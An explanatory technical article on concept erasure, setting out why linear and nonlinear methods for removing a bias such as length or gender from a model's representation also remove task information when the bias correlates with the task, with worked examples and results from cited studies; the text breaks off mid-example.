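# Erasing a bias from a model's representation when the bias is correlated with the task

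## What does it mean to erase a signal from a representation?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that edit the numbers a neural network computes internally to remove a chosen piece of information. Researchers developed it to make classifiers fairer, by keeping them from relying on attributes such as gender or race, and to interpret networks, by removing a piece of information and observing how the output changes. More recently, they have applied it to reward models, which score answers and supply the training signal for a language model.

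A reward model should score a correct answer above an incorrect one, whatever the length of either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics questions. For each question they took an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average, against 184 for the incorrect one) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model without a length bias would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not it was padded, but none of the five did. An older model performed at chance when the lengths were similar but usually ranked the padded correct answers above the incorrect ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against long answers, penalised padding instead.

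A longer answer sometimes deserves its higher score because it contains more. For that reason, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats part of the correlation between reward and length as irreducible. Finding where the network encodes length and deleting it is the obvious remedy for length bias, but it can also delete information about quality.

### Representations, probes and projections

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score or a classification. The list is the representation, X, a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Single coordinates rarely mean much, but directions often do. For example, answers may get longer along one direction and more polite along another. Each input also has two labels. The bias label Z is the signal to erase, such as length or gender, and the task label W is what X should still predict,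 such as correctness or profession.

To find out whether X encodes Z, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes only X as input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, w·x + b, and predicts Z = 1 when the sum is large enough. Its weights w form a direction. The simplest way to get this direction is to subtract the average of X over the short answers from its average over the long ones. Fein and colleagues use this method, called a difference-of-means probe.

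Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together: it is the average product of their deviations from their own means. When Z takes only the values 0 and 1, and p is the share of examples with Z = 1, the covariance between X and Z works out as

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean representations of the two groups. Apart from a scale factor, then, the covariance is the difference between the group means. Much of the theory rests on this identity.

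A projection deletes a direction from a representation x. If w has length 1, x·w measures how far x extends along w, and x′ = x − (x·w)w removes that part. The directions that a projection sends to zero make up its kernel, and its outputs make up its range. For example, when the sun is directly overhead, an object's shadow is a projection whose kernel is the vertical direction and whose range is the ground. On level ground, the kernel and range are at right angles, so the projection is orthogonal. If the ground slopes, the kernel stays the same but the range is tilted, so the projection is oblique.

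### Independence and conditional independence

For example, a network meant to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can instead learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. The following table is based on counts that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports for 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand.

| | Collapsed lung (W = 1) | No collapsed lung (W = 0) | Total |
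|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube (Z = 1) | 1,253 | 170 | 1,423 |
| No chest tube (Z = 0) | 1,943 | 15,871 | 17,814 |
| Total | 3,196 | 16,041 | 19,237 |

W and Z are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. If they were independent here, the top left cell would hold about 236 images, but it holds 1,253. The association strength β measures this departure from independence as P(W = 1 given Z = 1) minus P(W = 1 given Z = 0), which here is 0.88 − 0.11, or about 0.77.

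Conditional independence is the same test applied within each task class. X is conditionally independent of Z given W if, among images with a collapsed lung, X has the same distribution with and without a tube, and the same is true among images without a collapsed lung. Any difference within a class is within-class leakage.

Neither property implies the other. If X contained only the diagnosis, it would be conditionally independent of Z but still informative about Z, since 39% of the images with a collapsed lung show a tube and only 1% of the others do. For the reverse case, an example from He and colleagues takes W and Z to be two fair coin flips and lets X equal 1 exactly when they differ. X alone carries no information about Z, but X and W together determine Z.

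### The main linear erasers

Today's erasers descend from a handful of linear methods that appeared between 2020 and 2023. The first of these is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from X.
2. Project X so as to delete the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no probe beats a guess of the most common label.

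Ravfogel and colleagues tried it on word embeddings, which are representations of single words. At first, a linear probe could tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%. Deleting directions learned from data worked better than deleting hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Deleting ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-picked ones lowered it only to 80.7%.

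However, each round removes a dimension from X, and Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* why INLP needs so many rounds. The probes are support vector machines, whose direction depends on the examples near the boundary between the groups, so deleting that direction can leave most of the two groups separated. Their alternative, mean projection, computes μ₁ − μ₀, scales it to length 1 and deletes that direction. By their count, one such projection achieves what takes INLP 10 to 15. However, mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few can pull a group's mean away from where most of the group lies.

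*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which extends the idea to labels with more than two values. SAL computes the covariance between each coordinate of X and each component of Z, uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the directions of X that covary most with Z, and deletes them. For binary Z, SAL is equivalent to mean projection. The correction that Fein and colleagues apply to reward models is also equivalent to mean projection when they use a single probe at full strength.

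Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, asked which eraser changes X the least. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, has three steps. It first whitens the data, meaning that it re-centres and rescales X until every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. Then it deletes, by an orthogonal projection, the direction that covaries with Z. Finally it unwhitens, which undoes the rescaling. As a formula:

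r(x) = x − S P S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of X, S is the square root of its covariance matrix Σ (so that S⁻¹ does the whitening), and P is the orthogonal projection onto the direction S⁻¹ Cov(X, Z). If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. For binary Z, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE therefore subtracts a multiple of the same vector δ that mean projection deletes, but the size of the multiple also depends on the correlations among the coordinates. Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that leave zero covariance with Z, LEACE minimises the average squared distance between r(X) and X. This holds for every distance that comes from an inner product, including Euclidean distance.

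Belrose and colleagues give a four-point example. The first coordinate and Z are independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and the second coordinate is their sum.

| x | Z | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Mean projection and LEACE both make Z unrecoverable, since each output occurs once with each value of Z. But mean projection moves the points by an average squared distance of 2, while LEACE moves them by only 1, because it uses the first coordinate to rebuild the part of the second that was unrelated to Z.

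None of these erasers requires the task label W. "Least change" means the least change to X as a whole, with no extra weight on the parts the task needs, and most later work starts from this limitation. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, and He and colleagues both add W to the LEACE formula. Other work, such as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), goes beyond linear maps.

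### Linear guardedness

Linear erasers aim for linear guardedness. A representation X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor of Z from X achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss function. (The usual losses for training classifiers, such as cross-entropy, are convex.) Belrose and colleagues proved that, for binary Z, this holds exactly when the two groups have the same mean representation.

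If the group means are equal, a linear predictor has the same average output for both groups, because its average output over a group is its output at the group's mean. Under a convex loss, replacing the varying outputs with their average never increases the expected loss, so a constant does at least as well as the predictor. If the means differ, tilting the best constant predictor slightly along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the cross-entropy loss, so no constant is optimal.

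An affine eraser therefore achieves linear guardedness if and only if its matrix maps μ₁ − μ₀ to zero. Mean projection and LEACE meet this condition, as does SAL if it deletes enough directions.

Equal means are a much weaker condition than independence. *MUtE* (2026) defines full erasure as identical distributions of the edited representation across the groups of Z, which constrains spread and shape as well as the average. Mapping every input to the same vector would meet this definition, but the resulting representation would be useless. An eraser therefore always needs a second objective, to keep X informative about everything else.

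Linear guardedness also leaves several gaps:

- **Nonlinear probes.** After INLP had brought the linear probe on word embeddings down to chance, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. After mean projection, Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured 81.6%.
- **New data.** The group means match on the examples used for fitting, and only approximately elsewhere. He and colleagues find that the squared leftover difference (in whitened coordinates) scales with the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples, so small samples and large representations are a bad combination.
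- **Classifiers with many classes.** Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that a linear classifier with more than two classes can bring the erased label back. Picture four clusters at the corners of a square, with Z = 1 at two opposite corners. Both groups have their mean at the centre, so X linearly guards Z, but a four-way classifier that names the corner gives Z away.

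Within-class leakage is a further gap, and a large enough one to need separate treatment.

### Datasets and measures

Two datasets recur throughout this literature. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, which contains 397,340 English-language biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, with binary gender inferred from the pronouns. The task is to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence. The paper measures bias by the true-positive-rate gap, for example the share of female surgeons whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons minus the same share for male surgeons. With a word-count representation, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its percentage of women was 0.85, and it was still 0.74 after first names, pronouns and titles were deleted from the text. Removing the obvious words is evidently not enough,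 which is one reason to work on the representation instead.

The second dataset, CelebA, has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph is labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, so researchers can use any attribute as W and any other as Z. According to *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), labels such as "Attractive" and "Male" reflect annotators' perceptions and are not ground truth.

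In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used CelebA to show why average accuracy misleads. They trained a network to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the dataset. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. The network's average test accuracy was 94.8%, but when they split the test images into four groups by hair colour and gender, the lowest accuracy of any group, called the worst-group accuracy, was 41.1%.

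A common measure for probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 regardless of how rare the positives are. He and colleagues point out that an optimal linear probe fitted on the same data as the LEACE eraser outputs a constant, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction and is not evidence about new data.

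### Retrained and frozen readers

A reader is the downstream component that uses the edited representation, such as a profession classifier or the scoring layer of a reward model. Researchers refit a retrained reader after erasure, while a frozen reader keeps its old weights and receives the altered inputs. Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the last layer after INLP because they thought the projection might have harmed it. For language models and reward models, retraining often takes too many resources or defeats the purpose of a quick repair.

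How much the choice of eraser matters depends on whether the reader is retrained or frozen. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections have the same kernel, a linear reader retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either. LEACE therefore has no advantage over mean projection for such a reader. For a frozen reader, the range also matters, and the difference between erasers can be large. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, without retraining it. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL.

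Retraining a classifier after erasure can recover some accuracy but also bring back much of the bias. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, using representations from the language model BERT. Their profession classifier started with 79.3% accuracy and a gender gap of 0.198 (the root mean square over professions). After LEACE, the frozen classifier had 77.3% accuracy and a gap of 0.084. Refitting it raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP with 300 probes on BERT representations of the same biographies, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2% even after retraining, because no classifier can use task information that lay only in the deleted directions.

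## Why does removing the bias direction also remove task information?

A probe for the bias Z uses any feature of the representation X that predicts Z. When Z is correlated with the task variable W, the features that encode W also predict Z, so the direction that an eraser deletes contains some task information. The amount can be calculated with a standard identity in statistics.

### Splitting the covariance

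Across a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words, mainly because older children have both. Within a single year group the relation is much weaker. The law of total covariance separates these two effects: the covariance over a whole population is the average covariance within its groups plus the covariance between the group averages. He and colleagues apply it to X and Z, with the two task classes as the groups. If p is again the share of examples with Z = 1, the result is

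Cov(X, Z) = C + p(1 − p)β(ν₁ − ν₀).

Here C, the within-class part, is the average covariance between X and Z within the task classes, weighted by class size. The vectors ν₁ and ν₀ are the mean representations of the classes W = 1 and W = 0. The other term, the task part, is proportional to β and points along ν₁ − ν₀, the direction that separates the task classes.

Mean projection and LEACE both delete δ, the difference between the mean representations of the two Z groups. Dividing the identity by p(1 − p) gives

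δ = C / (p(1 − p)) + β(ν₁ − ν₀).

β is the weight of the task direction in the direction the eraser deletes. In the chest X-rays, β is about 0.77, so for any network, the average difference in representation between images with and without a tube includes about 0.77 times the average difference between images with and without a collapsed lung.

When W and Z are independent, β is 0 and the task part vanishes. At the opposite extreme, the representation contains no information about Z beyond what the task label provides, so C is 0 and δ is a multiple of ν₁ − ν₀. An eraser then deletes the task direction, even if the correlation is weak.

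### A worked example

In a simple example, a representation has two coordinates. The first is the task label W plus noise, and the second is the bias label Z plus independent noise of the same size. Each label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two labels agree on 90% of examples, so β = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An ideal eraser would delete only the second coordinate, leaving the means of the two task classes 1 apart along the first.

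Mean projection uses the group means instead. W averages 0.9 among examples with Z = 1, so their mean is (0.9, 1). The mean of the examples with Z = 0 is (0.1, 0). The difference is δ = (0.8, 1), not (0, 1). The task classes differ by ν₁ − ν₀ = (1, 0.8), so the task part of δ is 0.8 × (1, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.64), and the within-class part is the remaining (0, 0.36).

Deleting δ leaves only the direction at right angles to it, which is (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to length 1. Along this direction the task-class means are 0.78 × 1 − 0.62 × 0.8 = 0.28 apart. The noise is as large as before, so the gap has fallen from 1 to 0.28 with nothing to compensate. For any β, the remaining gap is

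(1 − β²) / √(1 + β²),

which equals 1 at β = 0, 0.67 at β = 0.5 and 0.28 at β = 0.8.

The average hides an uneven pattern. The table gives the position of each kind of example along the remaining direction, leaving out the noise.

| W | Z | Share of examples | Position after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.78 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | −0.62 |

The two common kinds of example are now almost in the same place, while the two rare kinds are 1.41 apart. He and colleagues derive this pattern for linear task scores in general, assuming normally distributed scores and equal separation of the task classes in both Z groups. Among pairs of one positive and one negative example, those that follow the correlation have 1 − β times the separation of those that share the same Z, and those that go against it have 1 + β times as much. In the example, 81% of all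 positive-negative pairs follow the correlation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC for the task falls from 0.92 (using the first coordinate alone) to 0.64.

Retraining the reader doesn't help here, since only one coordinate is left. Nor does switching to LEACE, which has the same kernel.

Mean projection can also introduce a bias into a frozen reader that had none. Suppose the reader used only the first coordinate, x₁, and so ignored the bias. After mean projection, that coordinate becomes 0.61x₁ − 0.49x₂, so within each task class the reader now gives lower scores to examples with Z = 1 than to examples with Z = 0.

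### Why trained probes also pick up the task

Because the bias is correlated with the task, the difference between the mean representations for Z = 1 and Z = 0 includes task information. A probe trained to predict Z might do better, since it could learn to ignore the task features when the bias features are sufficient. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that the probe can fail to ignore them even under ideal conditions, where some coordinates of X contain only the bias, others contain only the task, and the bias coordinates alone separate Z = 1 from Z = 0 perfectly.

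Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. (The support vector machines in INLP are of this type, and under mild conditions a probe trained for long enough with the logistic loss converges to the same solution.) It starts with a probe that uses only the bias coordinates and tilts its weight vector by a small angle θ towards the task coordinates:

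1. The tilt multiplies the bias weights by cos θ, so the nearest examples lose a little distance from the boundary. This loss is proportional to θ².
2. If the task features of those examples also point to the correct value of Z, the examples gain distance in proportion to sin θ, which is roughly θ. For a small enough tilt, the gain exceeds the loss.
3. Examples further from the boundary have distance to spare, so a small tilt doesn't make any of them the new nearest example at a shorter distance than before.

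The tilted probe has the wider margin, so the probe with the widest margin must put some weight on the task feature. This holds even if the bias and the task are correlated only among the few examples nearest to the boundary. Probes are known to use correlated features when these improve accuracy, but this result is stronger because the probe uses the task feature even though it could reach 100% accuracy without it.

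INLP then deletes the direction of this probe. If the probe has weight on both sets of features, the projection mixes them, as in 0.61x₁ − 0.49x₂ above, and later rounds cannot separate them. If the probe has weight only on the task features, the first round leaves the bias intact and damages the task features, completely removing any that occupies a single coordinate. Later rounds keep shrinking the representation, and with enough of them INLP can delete all the information in it.

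### Experiments on classifiers that ignore the bias

It is usually hard to tell whether an eraser removed the right features, so Kumar and colleagues built classifiers for which the correct outcome was known. They trained each one only on examples with the same value of Z, such as sentences without negation words, so that it could not learn to rely on Z. Erasing Z should not change the accuracy of these "clean" classifiers. They froze the classifiers and ran INLP with probes trained on datasets in which W and Z agreed to different degrees, starting from 50% agreement, which means no correlation.

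| Dataset | Task label W | Bias label Z | Accuracy after INLP, with correlated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Second sentence contradicts the first | Second sentence contains a negation word | Chance |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | Positive or negative sentiment | Author's race, inferred from wording and location | Below 60% |
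| Synthetic sentences | Sentence contains a number word | Sentence length | Chance |

The representations for the three real datasets came from the language model RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. Since INLP ran for the same number of rounds each time, the correlation must account for most of the loss of accuracy on that dataset. On the synthetic sentences, accuracy also fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

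Retraining the classifier after each round reduced the loss but did not prevent it. On the three datasets where Kumar and colleagues tried this, accuracy still dropped by more than 20% when the task and bias labels agreed more than 80% of the time.

A common safeguard is to stop INLP as soon as task accuracy starts to fall. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the synthetic sentences, which they could lengthen without changing anything else. With labels that agreed 80% of the time, when accuracy first fell, changing a sentence's length shifted the frozen classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. With retraining, the shift at the equivalent point was about 10 points. Stopping early can therefore leave a classifier that depends more on the bias than the original did.

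They also trained probes for Z on the clean representations, which should contain no bias features. When the labels were uncorrelated, the probes were about 50% accurate, as expected. Their accuracy rose with the correlation, even though the only information about Z still came through the task. This is the case C = 0 in the decomposition, where the only direction to delete is the task direction.

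In theory, INLP can shrink the whole representation to zero, but for real text the representation kept part of its length, probably because it also contains features unrelated to either label. Kumar and colleagues tested only INLP and adversarial removal, which trains the network so that a probe for Z fails. They conjecture that other probe-based methods share the problem. For difference-of-means methods, however, the problem follows from the decomposition, so no experiment is needed to show it.

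### Amnesic probing

The same mechanism affects research that uses erasure to study how a network works. A successful probe shows that X encodes a property, but not that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed to test for use by erasing the property and measuring the network's performance on its main task. If performance falls, they infer that the network was using the property.

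One experiment used INLP to erase properties from BERT's representations and measured the effect on word prediction. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech (such as "plural noun") lowered prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Erasing where phrases start barely changed it (94.0% before, 94.2% after), even though a probe could detect phrase starts with 85% accuracy. A probe's accuracy on a property was therefore a poor guide to how much erasing that property affected word prediction.

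Elazar and colleagues added two controls because erasure can cause unrelated damage. One deletes the same number of random directions, which should do less harm than deleting the property. The other gives the network back the property's true value and retrains the later layers. If performance recovers, they take the missing property to be enough to explain the loss. They also warned that their probes might rely on features that only correlate with the property, and advised caution about causal conclusions.

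Kumar and colleagues object to amnesic probing because their clean classifiers lost accuracy after INLP even though they did not use Z. The test would therefore wrongly identify these classifiers as using Z.

The two controls offer little protection against this error. A few random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions will rarely overlap much with the task direction, but the direction found by a probe for a correlated property will. Erasing the probe's direction can therefore do more damage than erasing random ones even if the model never used the property. Restoring the label can mislead too. In the worked example with noise of 0.5, erasure lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.64. The erased representation is a multiple of W − 0.8Z plus noise, so a reader given the true Z can work out W again, and its AUROC rises to 0.97. This recovery happens even though the original reader never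 used Z, so it doesn't show that the reader needed Z.

Defenders of the approach have replied in two ways. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, blame INLP. They repeated three of the BERT experiments with each eraser and with an equal number of random deletions. Accuracy before erasure was 94.1%.

| Erased property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
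|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP deleted between 240 and 779 directions, and in two of the three cases deleting random directions did more damage. Mean projection and LEACE deleted only 12 to 45 directions and passed the random control every time. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels after using these two methods, accuracy recovered to almost 97% in all three cases. After INLP, it recovered to 87% for grammatical role.

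This is good evidence that INLP causes a lot of avoidable damage. It doesn't resolve the objection about correlated labels, because the direction that mean projection and LEACE delete contains β(ν₁ − ν₀) by definition, and the controls these methods pass cannot detect it.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that the critics studied only linear erasure in models fine-tuned for a task, but drew conclusions about a much wider family of methods. The objection about fine-tuning has limited force because Kumar and colleagues kept their classifiers frozen during erasure in the main experiments. The objection about the wider family is stronger because some methods replace a property's value instead of erasing it, for example by editing the representation of a singular noun until it looks plural.

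Canby and colleagues compared erasure and replacement in BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not the nearer noun "keys". They measured how completely each method changed the subject's grammatical number and how little it changed the other noun's. They trained the probes for these measurements on a subsample in which the two numbers were independent, so that a probe for one would not rely on the other. No method was reliable in every layer, but replacement was more reliable than erasure in all of them. Their reply therefore defends causal experiments on representations but concedes much of the case against erasure.

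It is also unsafe to infer from an unchanged score that a network doesn't use the erased property. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) used INLP to erase the label that a classifier was meant to predict, and the classifier's performance did not drop.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that erasing a concept can leave some of it behind or affect other concepts, and that either problem confounds causal claims. A drop in accuracy after erasure is still informative if the erased property is independent of everything else the task needs, but few properties in natural language are that independent.

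### Three causes of loss

Correlated labels are not the only reason why erasure harms a task, and the other causes call for different remedies.

Estimation error can remove task information because researchers compute the deleted direction from a limited sample, and part of the resulting random error can lie along the task direction. Labels that are independent in the population also tend to correlate slightly in a sample. With n examples and balanced labels, β is typically about 1/√n away from 0, or 0.1 for 100 examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that the large number of dimensions in a network's activations makes probes especially likely to find spurious correlations. INLP is particularly prone to this loss because, as Dobrzeniecka and colleagues explain, its later rounds delete increasingly random directions. Using more data and deleting fewer directions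 both reduce the loss.

Removing the bias direction can remove task information even when the task and the bias are independent and the bias direction is estimated exactly, because a network may encode the two in directions that are not at right angles. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the size of this loss. If u and v are unit vectors in the task and bias directions, and r is the cosine of the angle between them, an orthogonal projection that deletes v leaves 1 − r² of the squared length of u, which is 36% at r = 0.8. An oblique projection can delete v and leave u unchanged, but it must stretch some other inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.7 at r = 0.8 and 7.1 at r = 0.99. Separating two nearly parallel directions therefore greatly amplifies any noise in the stretched directions.

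Correlated labels cause a loss of task information even with unlimited data and features at right angles, as in the worked example. *MANCE* (2026) tests for this cause. For each CelebA attribute it erases, it ranks the other 39 by how strongly they correlate with the erased one, then measures how well the eraser preserves the five most correlated and the five least correlated. Erasing "Male" while preserving its closest correlates is hard because they partly predict it. If an eraser preserves the least correlated attributes but damages the most correlated ones, it is removing information that tends to accompany the target as well as the target itself.

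## What do independence assumptions guarantee?

An eraser would do less damage if the bias and the task were unrelated. Researchers state this independence assumption in four ways, each with a different guarantee.

| Assumption | Meaning | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | W and Z are independent (β = 0) | The difference between the group means contains no task part |
| Within-class independence | X and Z are independent given W | X reveals nothing about Z beyond what W reveals |
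| Independent content | X depends on Z and on hidden content U, and U is independent of Z | Some eraser can remove Z and keep all of U |
| Orthogonal directions | The task and bias directions in X are at right angles | Deleting exactly the bias direction leaves the task direction intact |

Orthogonality does not imply any of the other assumptions. In the worked example above, the task and bias coordinates are orthogonal, but the labels are correlated. The second coordinate still depends on Z among examples with W = 1, which is within-class leakage. The first coordinate, which is the content to keep, is higher on average when Z = 1, so it also depends on the bias.

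Orthogonality also depends on the choice of units. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Rescaling a coordinate, however, never changes whether two variables are independent.

Assuming that the content U is independent of the bias Z is stronger than assuming that the label W is independent of Z. If U determines W and is independent of Z, then W is also independent of Z. The converse does not hold. For example, correctness could be independent of length while the amount of detail, which is also part of the content, is not.

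Within-class independence is better understood as a goal for the edited representation, X′, than as an assumption about the unedited one, X, where it rarely holds. For example, if X determines Z exactly, X cannot be independent of Z within a class that contains both values of Z. He and colleagues show that if X′ reached this goal, no score computed from it could predict Z with an AUROC above 1/2 + |β|/2, which is the best that W alone allows. For the chest X-rays, this limit is about 0.89. A probe that exceeds it has found within-class leakage, but there may still be leakage if a probe stays below it.

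### When an eraser can keep everything else

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham write the representation as X = f(U, Z), where Z is the bias and U is everything else in the representation. U is unobserved, but they assume that it is independent of Z and that f never gives the same output for two different inputs.

The eraser is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns X into X′, and the decoder estimates X from X′ and the true value of Z. Training penalises errors in this estimate and any dependence between X′ and Z. Since the decoder receives Z separately, X′ does not need to contain it. The method does not use the task label.

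The guarantee uses three quantities from information theory, all in bits. The entropy H(U) is the uncertainty about U, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The mutual information I(X; X′) is the amount by which knowing X′ reduces the uncertainty about X. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and X′ is independent of Z, then

I(X; X′) = H(X | Z) = H(U).

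The proof has four steps:

1. The encoder computes X′ from X alone, so once X is known, Z adds nothing about X′. The information that X′ has about X therefore equals the information it has about X and Z together.
2. That joint information splits into I(Z; X′), which is 0 by independence, and I(X; X′ | Z), which equals H(X | Z) − H(X | X′, Z).
3. Perfect rebuilding means that X′ and Z determine X. So H(X | X′, Z) is 0, and I(X; X′) = H(X | Z).
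4. For any fixed Z, each value of U gives its own value of X, so H(X | Z) = H(U | Z). Because U is independent of Z, this equals H(U).

No other representation that is independent of Z can keep more, since H(X | X′, Z) cannot be negative.

"Keeping all of U" means only that X′ and Z together determine U. X′ alone may carry no information about U. Suppose again that we have two fair coin flips, now U and Z, and that the encoder outputs 1 exactly when they differ. Both conditions of the theorem hold, but X′ alone tells us nothing about U. For a further result, Simai and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no reshuffling of the values of U leaves its distribution unchanged. This assumption rules out a fair coin but allows one that lands heads 70% of the time.

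The theorem applies to a representation that meets both conditions, but training may not produce one. A weaker bound holds when the rebuilding is imperfect. The mean squared error in recovering U, again with the help of Z, is then at most L² times the rebuilding error, where L measures how sensitive the recovered U is to small changes in X.

Only the last step of the proof assumes that U is independent of Z. Without that assumption, X′ keeps H(U | Z) bits and loses whatever information U and Z share. This loss does not show up in the training objective. For example, suppose an answer's quality is its length plus independent noise. The encoder could then output only the noise, which is independent of length and, together with length, determines quality. Both penalties would be zero, but X′ would record only how good an answer is for its length.

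### A simulation with dependent content

Simai and colleagues measured what happens as the content becomes more dependent on the bias. Their artificial content has three independent, normally distributed coordinates. They mix the first coordinate, weighted by α, with noise, weighted by √(1 − α²), and set Z to the quarter of the distribution that the mixture falls in. The content is independent of Z when α = 0, and the first coordinate determines Z when α = 1. The other two coordinates are always independent of Z. For each of nine values of α, they trained a new autoencoder on 6,000 examples and new probes to test it.

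The probe for Z stayed near chance (25%, since Z has four values) at every α. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable from X′. Only the first coordinate became gradually harder to recover as α increased, although most of its information was still recoverable up to α = 0.5.

A short calculation shows how much of that loss was unavoidable. If X′ is independent of Z, the shares of the first coordinate's variance that X′ and Z explain add up to at most 1. The quarter explains 0.86α² of the variance, so X′ can explain at most 1 − 0.86α².

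| α | Largest share of the first coordinate's variance that any such X′ can explain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 52% |
| 1 | 14% |

They also used the decoder for steering, which means changing the bias and leaving the content alone. They encoded an example, decoded it with a different value of Z and compared the result with the correct answer, which they knew because they had generated the data. The mean squared error rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.056 at α = 0.5 and 0.206 at α = 1, compared with about 1.5 for leaving the representation unchanged. A probe assigned the new value of Z to every converted example at every α, so this common test did not detect the growing error.

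The simulated content violates the reshuffling assumption because a rotation leaves its normal distribution unchanged. Steering was still nearly exact at α = 0, which is mildly reassuring about violations of this assumption.

Real content is unlikely to divide so neatly into coordinates that do and don't depend on the bias. In the same paper's experiments on toxic text, a prompt's topic alone predicts whether it is toxic with 71.4% accuracy (chance is 50%). An eraser that hides toxicity completely must therefore also hide part of the topic.

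### A ceiling on what perfect erasure can keep

The first two steps of the proof above do not involve U, so they hold without any assumption about hidden content. They show that if X′ is independent of Z, then I(X; X′) is at most H(X | Z), a limit stated in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025). An eraser reaches this limit when X′ and Z together determine X.

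We can see what the ceiling allows by using the labels from the worked example without the noise, so that X is the pair (W, Z).

| W | Z | Share of examples | Output of the eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | Same |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | Same |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | Different |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | Different |

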